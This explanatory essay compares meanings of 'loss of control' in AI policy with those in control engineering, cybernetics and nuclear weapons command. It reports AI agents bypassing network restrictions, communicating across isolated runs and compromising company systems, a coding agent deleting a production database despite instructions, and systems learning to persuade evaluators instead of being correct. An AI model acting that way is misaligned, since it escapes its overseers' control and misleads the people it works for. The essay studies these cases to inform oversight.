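# Engineering and Military Meanings of "Control" Behind "Loss of Control" in AI Risk

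## What "loss of control" means in AI policy and which older uses it echoes

"Loss of control" is a common name in government and at the United Nations for the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) systems will come to act outside human direction. Engineers, nuclear weapons officers, military commanders, information security managers and pilots had settled meanings for the phrase, or for similar phrases, before policymakers applied it to AI.

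People in different fields would understand the sentence "we could lose control of the system" differently. An engineer would picture a machine or process drifting out of its safe limits while the controller fails to bring it back. A nuclear weapons officer would wonder whether someone could use a weapon without authority, and perhaps also whether the weapon would work if the order were genuine. A commander would think of forces that no longer receive orders or no longer follow them. A security manager would assume that the system holds data and ask who had gained access to it. A pilot would think of an aircraft that has left its intended flight path and no longer responds normally.

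Officials do hear sentences of this kind. In September 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2026), in *AI Is at a Turning Point*, wrote that recent cybersecurity incidents had given a preview of "what it looks like to lose control of AI". Two weeks later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he told the Council that "uncontrolled AI agents" had launched coordinated cyberattacks. (An agent, here, is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision.)

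### Misalignment and AI loss of control

Policy documents usually explain loss of control over AI with a second term, misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims that differ from those its developers or users intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review that Bengio leads, describes two ways misalignment can arise. First, developers may set a goal that only approximates what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. Second, a system may draw the wrong general lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

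AI loss of control is a situation in which AI systems operate outside human control. Misalignment is a possible cause, but either can occur without the other. A chatbot that threatens a user, as an early version of one leading product did, is misaligned, but its developer can still correct or withdraw it. For severe cases, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions: the system has the capabilities to undermine control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. The propensity could come from misalignment or from a person who deliberately directs the system to escape oversight. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, add malfunction as a cause, which they think would remain even if researchers solved misalignment.

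People might also lose control more slowly, without any system working against them, by relying on AI for more and more decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this passive loss of control and focuses mostly on the active kind.

### Two official definitions

Two texts matter most here because large groups of technical and policy experts negotiated both through several drafts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a loss of control scenario as one in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

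The other text is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. It is part of a code of practice that the Commission released in July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The chapter defines loss of control as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Developers who sign the code must assess their most advanced models for this risk, as well as for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, offensive cyber capability and harmful manipulation. The chapter lists misalignment first among the possible sources of loss of control, ahead of deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed.

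The main difference is that the first definition excludes failures people can easily reverse, while the EU wording has no such condition. The chapter lists irreversibility separately, among features that can contribute to any systemic risk. Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding system that wiped a company's entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. In their reading, the event fits the EU definition because nobody was reliably directing the system, but it does not fit the first because people regained control without difficulty. However, they consider the EU sentence by itself. The chapter as a whole covers only risks that have a significant impact on the EU market, which one deleted database would hardly have.

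The *International AI Safety Report* changed its definition of loss of control between 2025 and 2026. The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", and Stix and colleagues observed that this left it unclear whether a very costly recovery would count. The 2026 definition includes such cases. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the new definition because it limits emergency planning to catastrophic cases, and bases its framework on the distinction between recovery that is "extremely costly" and recovery that is "impossible".

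A newer official definition is closer to the EU's. It comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body that the UN General Assembly set up. The panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) applies the term wherever people have no dependable way to "direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts autonomously. Like the EU's definition, it does not depend on whether people could regain control.

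Whether a real event counts as loss of control depends on which of these wordings is used. The panel's summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, reports that between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests bypassed network restrictions, communicated across runs that were supposed to stay separate, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. Because people stopped the activity, the episode does not meet the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition. It arguably meets the EU's, since agents that evade their restrictions are not under reliable direction. The panel treats the episode as a warning of one route to loss of control and gives no probability for a severe case.

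Some critics reject the label "loss of control" altogether. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that talk of models escaping control presents a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and draws attention away from the company's liability. A definition that mentions only humans and a model does leave open which humans had the duty to keep control.

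Between a disobedient chatbot and the end of human control over the future lies a great deal of ground. An AI policy practitioner whom the researchers behind *Signals in the Noise* (2026) interviewed called the term "poorly defined to date" and said it covers a "very wide spectrum". Stix and colleagues tried to divide that spectrum. They went through 130 works on the implications of advanced AI, found 40 loss of control scenarios, and kept the 12 that gave enough detail for an estimate of economic damage. From these they derived three grades:

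- Deviation covers events that cause some harm but are fairly easy to contain, with damage below about $1.4 billion. The figure comes from a US government threshold for a national-level cyberattack, adjusted for inflation.
- Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control covers permanent outcomes of the greatest severity, such as human extinction, which four of the 12 scenarios describe.

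The grades are useful as vocabulary, but the measurement behind them is rough. They were meant to rate each scenario separately for severity and for persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). But both ratings use the same economic estimate, so the graph cannot distinguish a severe but brief disaster from a mild one that is hard to stop.

### The same phrase in other safety-critical fields

Before building their own scheme, Stix and colleagues looked for an existing definition of "loss of control" in industries with longer experience of dangerous systems. They found many conflicting definitions.

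In defence documents alone, loss of control could mean an adversary taking over an autonomous or nuclear weapon, the theft or compromise of information, a mishap in air combat, or interference with command and control (the means by which a commander directs forces). Aviation and space regulators used it for an aircraft that departs from its intended flight path, a drone that its remote pilot can no longer command, and a space station made uncontrollable by a collision with debris. The nuclear industry used it for a runaway chain reaction, as at Chernobyl, and for a radioactive source that its licensed holder had lost. Cybersecurity agencies used it for unauthorised access to personal information, road safety officials for a car rotating off the driver's intended path, and drug regulators for the uncontrollable spread of chronic or latent infections.

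The paper concludes that none of these definitions could be transferred to AI, for two reasons. The meanings vary too much, often within a single field. A future AI system might also drive the loss of control itself, as an agent, which in the paper's view other sectors have not yet meaningfully accounted for.

The variety of definitions is a good reason not to adopt any one of them whole, but a weaker reason not to borrow parts, since two fields can define loss of control differently and still share a method for detecting it or a way of thinking about recovery. The table simplifies the five readings from the imagined meeting to make their parts easier to compare.

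| Who controls | What is controlled | What counts as loss | What recovery looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control engineering: an automatic controller or a human operator | A machine or process | It leaves its safe limits and the controller fails to correct it | Corrective action brings it back, if enough time and power remain |
| Nuclear weapons: political leaders and the people they authorise | Weapons and the means of using them | Someone can use a weapon without authority, or a proper order does not work | Officers regain custody, disable the weapon or restore the chain of orders; nothing reverses a detonation |
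| Military command: a commander | Assigned forces | Orders do not arrive, or the forces do not act on them | Communications return, or another commander takes over |
| Information security: the organisation that holds the data | Data and access to it | Someone without authority obtains the data | The organisation closes the breach, but usually cannot recall copies |
| Aviation: the pilot | An aircraft | It departs from its intended path and the pilot cannot fly it normally | The pilot returns it to normal flight, if height allows |

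The older uses differ most in whether recovery is possible. A pilot may have only seconds to regain control but can then fly home normally, while a company that has leaked its customers' records can repair its systems completely and still never get the records back. A listener's profession may therefore shape whether "loss" sounds temporary or final, and the two official AI definitions differ on this same point.

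The second column bears on the argument about agency. Soldiers, unlike a boiler, a warhead, a database or an aircraft, have aims of their own, and they can misunderstand an order, improvise or refuse it. Military command is therefore closer to the AI case than the review's conclusion implies, although the sense the review found in defence documents was interference with command, not disobedience within it.

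All five rows also assume that somebody had control to begin with, which is disputed in the case of AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites the objection that people never had control of AI and so cannot lose it. In response, it defines control as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, rather than as power over a machine. Under that definition, people can lose control through disruption that AI causes, even if no AI system gains control.

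### Borrowing, resonance and effect

The AI phrase clearly resembles the older ones, but what follows from the resemblance is less clear because people tend to conflate three separate claims.

To call "loss of control" borrowed is to claim that people working on AI took the phrase, or the ideas behind it, from engineering, the armed forces, security or aviation. Some recent authors certainly borrowed ideas. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, start from a school of safety engineering that treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within its safety constraints. Chin and colleagues draw on control theory and on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. But both papers appeared after the phrase was already in official use, so they cannot show where it came from.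 Chin and colleagues also complain that even extensive discussions of AI loss of control seldom establish what control is, which would be surprising if the field had imported a technical term along with its definition. Stix and colleagues found that most of the 130 works they reviewed did not use the phrase, and they suspect that it is a fairly new label for this kind of threat. "Losing control" is also ordinary English, so two fields can arrive at it independently.

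"Loss of control" resonated with officials if they understood the AI warning through a meaning they already knew. This could be true even if no AI writer had ever read an aviation manual. The best evidence would be officials' own accounts of how they understood the phrase. Comparisons that experts offer them are weaker evidence. For example, Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, said in the panel's press release that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity had learned to manage high-risk systems through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards. The remark compares AI with older fields for an audience of governments, but it concerns those fields' safety practices rather than what they mean by control, and it doesn't show what anyone in the audience thought.

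The claim of effect, that officials accepted the risk more readily because the words were familiar, is the hardest of the three to establish. Testing it would require some idea of how the same officials would have reacted to "misalignment" or "rogue AI", and a way to separate the influence of the wording from everything else that reached them, including the incidents of 2026. There is also evidence that familiar words were not always enough. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology's report on warning signs for a security audience, notes that people in AI policy often regard loss of control as speculative and close to science fiction.

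## Control as feedback, from steam governors to cybernetics

In engineering, control usually means feedback. A controller senses a system's state, compares it with a goal, acts to reduce the difference, and repeats. Engineers call this cycle a control loop and the controlled system the plant. They lose control when the loop can no longer bring the plant back to where they want it. For simple systems, they can calculate exactly when that happens, and it is often earlier than an onlooker would guess.

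### The steam-engine governor

A steam engine speeds up when its load falls or its steam pressure rises. James Watt's governor counters this with weighted arms that spin with the engine's shaft. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. When it slows, they drop and the valve opens again. England had more than 75,000 governors by 1868, according to *Feedback Control*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides.

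The first theoretical study of these devices, *On Governors* by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, appeared in the same year. Maxwell observed that Watt's design never quite restores the original speed. If the driving power rises, the engine settles at a slightly higher speed, because only a higher speed holds the arms out and keeps the valve partly closed. Maxwell wanted to call such devices moderators. In his terms, a true governor keeps adding resistance while the engine runs too fast, and so returns the engine to the same speed under any load within the machine's working limits.

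Maxwell's main subject was how a governor can make an engine's speed less steady. After a small disturbance, the engine's departure from its steady speed can grow continually, shrink continually, or swing back and forth with growing or shrinking swings. A system is stable if its departures shrink, with or without swings. Growing swings come from overcorrection. A brake that keeps tightening while the engine runs too fast is at its tightest when the speed returns to normal, so the engine slows too far, the brake then loosens too far, and the cycle repeats.

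Maxwell found that making a governor stronger improves control only up to a limit. Beyond that limit, the machine develops "an oscillating and jerking motion" that grows until the governor reaches the end of its travel. Fleeming Jenkin had built a governor with adjustable power. As adjustments made its regulation more rapid, the governor eventually began to dance and the main shaft to jerk.

For Jenkin's governor, Maxwell worked out where the limit lies. The motion is a sum of terms that grow or shrink exponentially, and all the disturbances die away only if

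(F/M + Y/B) × Y/B > G/B

Here M is the inertia of the engine, B is the inertia of the governor's moving part, F measures how strongly the governor responds to excess speed, Y is the friction that damps the governor's motion, and G is the braking the governor applies per unit of its movement. If G is too large for the damping, the condition fails. Maxwell's remedy was to increase Y by hanging a weight in a thick liquid. He could not find the complete condition for more complicated machines. Edward Routh found a general test in 1876, and Adolf Hurwitz independently found an equivalent one in 1895.

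### Controllability and observability

Stability concerns how a system behaves with its controller attached. In *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), Rudolf Kalman asked what any controller could achieve with a given plant, meaning the system to be controlled. He described the plant by its state, the smallest set of numbers needed now to predict its future behaviour. Inputs are the quantities a controller can change, such as a car's steering angle, and outputs are those it can measure, such as the car's speed.

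A system is controllable if, from every possible state, some sequence of inputs will bring it to the desired state in a finite time. It is observable if measuring the outputs for a finite time is enough to work out the whole state.

One of Kalman's examples, two identical systems side by side, shows how both properties can fail. Suppose that two identical rooms share a boiler that heats them equally. Let x₁ and x₂ be the number of degrees by which each room is warmer than the air outside, and let u be the heat from the boiler. In suitable units,

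dx₁/dt = −x₁ + u and dx₂/dt = −x₂ + u

Subtracting one equation from the other removes u, so the boiler cannot change the temperature difference between the rooms, and the system is not controllable. If the only gauge shows the sum x₁ + x₂, the system is not observable either, because rooms at 15 and 25 degrees give the same reading as two rooms at 20, now and at every later time. Gilbert (1963) described such systems as having "dynamic modes of behavior" that cannot be detected from the available measurements.

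In the rooms, the hidden difference fades by itself. Changing −x to +x in both equations makes departures grow instead. A controller could then hold the sum constant, with a normal gauge reading, while the two states grew without limit in opposite directions.

### How a system becomes unrecoverable

If the input can be any size, as in Kalman's main theorems, a controller can return a controllable linear system from any state in as short a time as desired. Real valves, rudders and motors have limits. Kalman noted a known result that if the input cannot exceed a fixed size, then in the system's unstable directions, the controller can bring it back only from within a bounded set of states, called the recoverable region.

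The simplest case has a single number for its state:

dx/dt = 0.5x + u, where u must lie between −1 and 1

The goal is x = 0. Without control, x grows by about 65 per cent every second. Suppose that x starts at some positive value x₀. The controller's strongest correction is u = −1, which gives dx/dt = 0.5x − 1. This is negative, meaning that x falls, only if x is below 2. At exactly 2 the correction and the growth cancel. Above 2, x rises even though the controller is doing all it can. By symmetry the same holds for negative values, so recovery is possible only while |x| is below 2. The full solution is

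x(t) = 2 − (2 − x₀)e^(0.5t)

and x gets back to zero after 2 ln(2/(2 − x₀)) seconds.

Now suppose the controller needs one second to detect the problem and respond. During that second, u is zero and x grows by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65. So x must start below 2/1.65, or about 1.21, to still be below 2 when the correction begins.

| Starting value of x | If control acts at once | If control acts after one second |
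|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Back to 0 in 0.6 seconds | Back to 0 in 2.1 seconds |
| 1.2 | Back to 0 in 1.8 seconds | Back to 0 in about 10 seconds |
| 1.3 | Back to 0 in 2.1 seconds | Never recovers |
| 1.9 | Back to 0 in 6 seconds | Never recovers |
| 2.1 | Never recovers | Never recovers |

Control can therefore be lost before anything looks wrong. A system that starts at 1.3 with the slower controller is already unrecoverable, but it takes almost nine-tenths of a second to pass 2. Until then, an operator who knew only that the controller can handle anything below 2 would think the system was well within its limit, and an alarm set at 2 would sound too late.

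The useful alarm level depends on the delay. For a delay of T seconds the limit is 2e^(−0.5T), which is 0.74 for two seconds and 0.16 for five. Doubling the strength of the control doubles the limit, but each further 1.4 seconds of delay halves it, so making up for a long delay takes a much stronger control. A constant push of 0.5 in the wrong direction also lowers the limit, from 2 to 1 when there is no delay, because it uses up half of the control.

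### Stein on controlling unstable systems

Gunter Stein, an engineer at Honeywell, lectured in 1989 on systems that behave like this one. In the printed version, *Respect the Unstable*, Stein (2003) warned that society was letting control engineers run more and more dangerous machines while the engineers' journals increasingly valued abstract mathematics over physical consequences.

Stein's first illustration is a stick balanced upright on the hand. A long broomstick is easy to balance, a short stick is hard and a very short one is impossible, because a shorter stick falls away faster. The rate is √(g/L), where g is the acceleration of gravity and L is the stick's length. Stein assumed that people have good control up to about two cycles a second, and calculated that the task becomes much harder once the stick is shorter than about a foot and a half.

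A faster or cleverer controller helps only so much, because of a result that Hendrik Bode found. Engineers measure a loop's sensitivity, s, at each frequency of disturbance. A value below 1 means that the controller reduces the disturbance's effect, and a value above 1 means that the controller makes it worse. Bode's integral fixes the total of the logarithm of sensitivity over all frequencies:

∫ ln|s| dω = π × (the sum of the system's unstable growth rates)

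For a stable system the total is zero, so every improvement at one frequency causes an equal deterioration at others. For an unstable system the total is positive, so deterioration outweighs improvement whatever the design. Stein compared the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never get rid of it. In theory, a designer could spread the deterioration thinly over an infinite range of high frequencies. But physical equipment responds predictably only up to a certain frequency, which Stein called the available bandwidth, and all the deterioration has to fit below it.

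The X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings, came close to this limit. In some conditions it diverged at a rate of about 6 per second, which Stein likened to balancing a one-foot stick. The flexing of its fuselage and the sampling rate of its computers limited the available bandwidth to about 40 radians per second, which is less than seven times the rate of divergence. Stein's rule of thumb is at least ten times. He calculated that even the best possible controller would amplify some disturbances by a factor of about 1.75 and fall short of the usual military safety margins. Several design teams tried and failed to find an acceptable controller. They had started with formal design methods that hid the limit, and they didn't agree that it was real until late in the project, after heated argument. The aircraft flew because it received an exemption from the specification,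 and it completed 374 test flights without incident.

Stein also stressed that any controller with limited power can stabilise an unstable system only within a region around its normal state, as in the worked example. The Swedish JAS-39 Gripen fighter crashed on landing in 1989 because its control surfaces reached their maximum speed of movement and the loop became unstable. Engineers redesigned the control laws, but a second Gripen crashed in 1993 for similar reasons. Designers of unstable aircraft must restrict what a pilot can command. This is one reason for a flight envelope, the limits within which they intend the aircraft to fly.

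Stein's most serious example is the Chernobyl accident of 1986. The reactor was unstable at low power because more steam in its cooling tubes strengthened the nuclear reaction, which made more steam. Power fell far below the permitted minimum of 700 megawatts of heat. The operators raised it to 200 by withdrawing control rods, and an automatic controller then held it there. To maintain that level, the operators withdrew more rods, until only six to eight remained in the reactor, although the regulations required 30. Power stayed steady while the reactor moved into a condition from which, in Stein's account, the operators could not safely recover. When they cut the steam to a turbine for a planned test, steam built up in the tubes. The controller drove in every available bank of rods at full speed, but this was too little and too slow to stop the power from rising. It reached an estimated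 100 times the reactor's rated capacity.

The instability was moderate. Stein estimated its rate at 1.5 to 2 per second, similar to that of a ten-foot broomstick and much slower than the X-29's. The rods' limited speed and the operators' decision to disable the automatic shutdown circuits mattered more. Stein thought those circuits could have saved the plant even late in the sequence. He counted the operators and their rules as part of the control system, and faulted the designers for relying on written rules instead of reliable hardware to keep the reactor out of its unstable range. Stein called his reading of the accident very simplified and took his facts from a single seminar.

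### Requisite variety

A controller can also fail because it has too few different responses. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called this limit the law of requisite variety in 1956. The table illustrates it with an air-conditioning unit that has three settings, in a room that can face three kinds of weather.

| Disturbance | Heat | Do nothing | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold day | Comfortable | Cold | Very cold |
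| Mild day | Warm | Comfortable | Cold |
| Hot day | Very warm | Warm | Comfortable |

A unit with all three settings can keep the room comfortable every day. If the cooling breaks, the best it can do on a hot day is leave the room warm. Each column contains three different outcomes, so using one response for two kinds of weather always produces two different outcomes. To keep the outcome the same, the unit needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

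*The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online reference page, gives the general form as V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K. V(E) is the variety of outcomes, V(D) that of disturbances and V(R) that of responses. K is buffering, which weakens disturbances before any response, as thick walls do with weather. The subtraction works if variety means the logarithm of the number of possibilities. With three kinds of weather, two responses and no buffering, the number of outcomes must be at least 3/2, and therefore at least two.

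Ashby later noticed that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had proved a similar result about communication, a theorem on how much error a correction channel can remove. Ashby's 1958 paper, *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems*, set out to connect the law with this theorem. On this view, a controller works like a correction channel, and its capacity limits how much error it can correct.

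Ashby's law sets a minimum requirement for control, but meeting it doesn't guarantee control. A unit with all three settings still fails if its thermometer is broken, or if it starts cooling after the guests have left. In the worked example, the controller can choose from infinitely many values between −1 and 1, yet it still loses control of the system if x starts too high. Chin and colleagues extend requisite variety to include how much power a controller has and how often it can intervene. Their version covers the worked example but gives up the simple counting that made Ashby's law precise.

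### What Turing, Wiener and Good meant by control

The mathematician Alan Turing raised the possibility that machines could escape human control in two talks from 1951. In one, he argued that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes the other talk, in which Turing imagined people keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments".

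Neither argument uses feedback theory. Turing compared the intelligence of machines and humans, and by "control" he meant rule, as a government controls a country. Switching off the power is a control action in the engineers' sense, but he did not ask whether people would know in time when to do so. He supposed that it might work, but worried that humanity would still feel "greatly humbled".

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, pointed out in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that "human action is a feedback action". To prevent a disaster, people need both a way to change the machine's course and enough information to know when to do so. Wiener compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may work perfectly but the patient cannot stand for lack of feedback about the body's position. If a machine processes data faster than people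 can follow, they may not realize they need to turn it off until it is too late.

This argument would be much weaker without observability and a short enough delay. It does not require the machine to be especially fast or intelligent. In one of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and a huge stock of unsaleable bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The delay is dangerous because it is long compared with the time the damage takes to build up.

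Wiener's best-known warning follows from the same reasoning. He wrote that people who use a machine that acts too quickly and irreversibly for them to interrupt should be "quite sure" that they have given it the purpose they really want, and not just something that looks like it. A wrong purpose is less serious when somebody can see the results and correct it, but with such a machine the designers have to get the purpose right at the start.

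Wiener also argued that slavery contradicts itself because masters want slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, and he expected the same conflict with capable machines. That argument would hold even if there were no delay. He also wrote that draughts-playing programs "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. He meant that the programs learned to beat their makers after 10 to 20 hours of play, but the makers could still have switched them off.

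In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good predicted that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote the prediction often leave out this condition, according to a Gizmodo discussion of Good's paper. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also design better machines, which would design better ones still. This self-reinforcing growth resembles the worked example's equation, but Good used "under control" in its everyday sense and gave no account of sensing, delay or corrective power. His condition is also strange for an engineer, because the controller would get its instructions from the system it controls.

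Of the three, only Wiener drew a conclusion about machines from the theory of feedback. Even he introduced the idea of machines taking over by citing the novelist Butler, whom Turing had also cited.

### Does alignment need control theory?

Some recent work tries to restore the engineering meaning of control. Chin and colleagues list four requirements for being in control, including a working control loop and requisite variety. Applied strictly, the engineers' approach would require a developer to state which measurements show that an AI agent is going wrong, how long people take to respond, and how much they can still change by then. Without these answers, the developer would have no grounds for saying that somebody could stop the agent in time.

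Chin and colleagues nevertheless reject the engineering definitions as too narrow, because "not everything in the world is an engineered system". A teacher can control a class, and a party can control a government, without the physical interventions those definitions assume. Kalman's theorems are also limited to linear systems with a known equation and a finite list of state variables, assumptions he called "very restrictive but standard". Nobody has such an equation for an AI agent that writes software or negotiates with other agents.

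A deeper objection is that control theory offers no way to choose the target. Kalman set the desired state to zero, and every calculation in the worked example depends on zero being the right target. In a misaligned system the target itself is wrong, and a feedback loop can be stable, fast and powerful and still hold the system precisely there. Control theory can nonetheless help people judge whether they could interrupt such a system in time, provided that they can measure the departure that matters.

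## Positive and negative control of nuclear weapons since the 1950s

A feedback controller usually has one target, but the people responsible for nuclear weapons have two that conflict. The weapons must always work when a legitimate authority orders their use, and they must never explode otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver examined this always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a book about civilian control of the American arsenal. A lock that stops a deranged officer from firing a weapon also stops a loyal officer who has received a genuine order but not the combination. Giving officers standing permission to fire if they lose contact with headquarters helps to deter a surprise attack, but a communications failure could then start a war.

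The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, requires both positive and negative control and notes that insiders call these requirements the "always/never rule". But the political scientist Scott Sagan wrote that the military commands "have been asked to do the impossible", in a passage quoted in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

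### Conflicting uses of "positive control"

Feaver uses "positive control" for the measures that ensure nuclear weapons work when properly ordered, and "negative control" for those that prevent accidental or unauthorized use. A country can therefore lose either kind of control. If orders cannot reach the missile crews, it has lost positive control even though nothing has exploded.

Some specialists follow this usage. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, Hayes (2026) defines positive control as the assurance that the weapons can always be used. In *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, Harvey (2019) writes that the command system must provide both positive and negative control in a crisis, but does not define either term.

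Official texts use the terms more loosely than Feaver does. *Nuclear Surety* requires weapons to be "safe, secure, and under positive control", and whoever has custody of a weapon is expected to maintain that control at all times. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) says that the requirement for positive control does not change in war, then explains how an American unit keeps custody of a weapon until an order releases it to an allied unit. In both texts, positive control includes much of what Feaver calls negative control.

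The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bomber force, used "positive control" to mean a procedure also known as Fail Safe. Bombers could take off on a warning that might prove false, but the crews turned for home at a preset point unless they had received a coded order to continue. Crews that received the order still had to check it, according to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*. Another Time article from the period, *SAC's Deadly Daily Dozen*, reported that two crewmen and the pilot had to authenticate the signal, and called the system "damnfool-proof".

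In Feaver's terms, the rule that silence means "go home" is negative control, and the radio network that carries the order to attack is positive control. The U.S. Air Force's 1958 *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* reports that the "go" word had reached 95 per cent of the aircraft in tests. At that rate, about one in 20 would have turned back from a real war. The Air Force expected better equipment to bring the figure close to 100 per cent. The memo also claimed that launching the bombers on a false alarm would not carry "the slightest risk", which ignored the danger of a crash.

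"Loss of control" also has an official meaning for nuclear weapons. According to *Nuclear Surety*, the Department of Defense's security standard aims to "prevent loss of control of nuclear weapons", and lists this separately from preventing unauthorised access and unauthorised detonation. If guards fail to keep intruders away from a weapon, they must do whatever is necessary to regain control of it immediately. The department's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* lists loss of control with theft and unauthorised use. In these documents, the phrase mainly refers to losing physical possession of a weapon, and the security standard treats that loss as something guards can reverse.

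### From separate cores to coded locks

In the late 1940s, negative control depended mostly on keeping the parts of a bomb away from the people who would drop it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of the weapons to a civilian commission, and crews had to insert a bomb's nuclear core before the bomb could produce a nuclear explosion. Presidents transferred most of the stockpile to the armed forces during the 1950s. Sealed weapons then removed the other barrier, because their cores were already inside. Burr (2010) describes the first exercise to use powerful bombs of this type, a 1958 test in which SAC kept B-52s continuously in the air. President Eisenhower did not let the aircraft carry the bombs until some weeks into the exercise.

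Once the military held complete weapons, control depended more on other safeguards. The two-person rule requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Each must be certified as reliable and know the task well enough to notice if another does something wrong or unauthorised. The rule protects against one disloyal or careless person but not against two who collude.

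The permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right number. President Kennedy ordered these locks for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO in June 1962. He had stopped sending weapons to allies in Europe until plans for the locks were in place, according to the National Security Archive. Officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a psychotic individual might try to fire one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had objected that no single device could increase both safety and readiness.

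The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains Kennedy's order and the advice behind it from Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser. Wiesner listed four possible purposes for the locks, from the easiest to the hardest:

- to stop one psychotic individual
- to meet the legal and political requirements of American control
- to prevent American or allied troops from using the weapons without authority in a crisis or in combat
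- to make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it

Existing safeguards already met the first aim in part. The last aim could not be met without a mechanism that destroyed the weapon if somebody tried to bypass the lock. The equipment on offer was simple. Larger weapons would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number, and some bombs would get a combination lock over the socket for an arming plug. The arming plugs for short-range missiles would stay in safes that could destroy their contents.

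Wiesner did not expect the locks to make the weapons less reliable mechanically. However, a weapon would not work if its number failed to arrive from headquarters, so reliability now depended partly on communications. Officials could adjust the balance between always and never without rebuilding the weapon, by choosing how far up the chain of command to hold the numbers. In an emergency, they could release the numbers to the officers guarding the weapons, which would restore both the old readiness and the old risk.

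The rest of the arsenal did not immediately get the same locks. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on long-range missiles until a feasibility study was ready. Burr cites the memoir of Don Clawson, a former B-52 pilot, who recalled that no electronic interlock stopped a crew from arming and dropping its bombs. Looking back, Clawson was amazed at how completely the system had relied on the crews' integrity. Today, missile, submarine and strategic bomber crews all need a code sent from outside.

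That code comes with an emergency action message, the coded order that follows the president's decision. A crew has to receive the message, decode it and authenticate it (confirm that it comes from a proper authority). If the weapon has a PAL, the crew must then unlock it. Hayes found, in an instruction released by US Strategic Command, SAC's successor, that the command estimates the probability that crews complete all these steps in time. But it does not include this estimate in its figure for weapon reliability. In Hayes's example, a missile works 90 per cent of the time and its crew receives and carries out a valid order 85 per cent of the time, so the real chance of success is 76.5 per cent.

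Environmental sensing devices inside the weapon are a further safeguard. They keep the arming circuit open until the weapon experiences the conditions of a genuine delivery, such as the acceleration of a missile launch. A thief who has the warhead cannot easily reproduce these conditions, and most accidents are unlikely to produce them.

Delegating launch authority in advance has the opposite effect. Because an enemy might kill the president first, the Eisenhower administration gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies. Burr calls this one of the most sensitive official secrets of the Cold War. Fail Safe delegated much less. In March 1958 the Air Force's chief of staff told SAC's commander to launch the alert bombers automatically in a defence emergency, but the crews needed a further order to attack.

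Soldiers rather than presidents fire nuclear weapons, so every nuclear state must eventually delegate the ability to fire them. The important choice is whether to do so in peacetime, early in a crisis or only after heavy fighting. Arceneaux (2023) argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that early delegation increases the danger of nuclear use even if neither side has crossed the other's red lines.

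### Three checks in series

A government cannot escape the dilemma just by adding checks, because each added check stops more true orders as well as more false ones. Suppose an order must pass three checks that err independently, each of which wrongly passes 1 per cent of false orders and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of true ones. A false order then gets through with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. A true order gets through with probability 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97 per cent, so the checks block about 3 per cent of true orders. The error rates are invented, but the pattern holds for any small rates.

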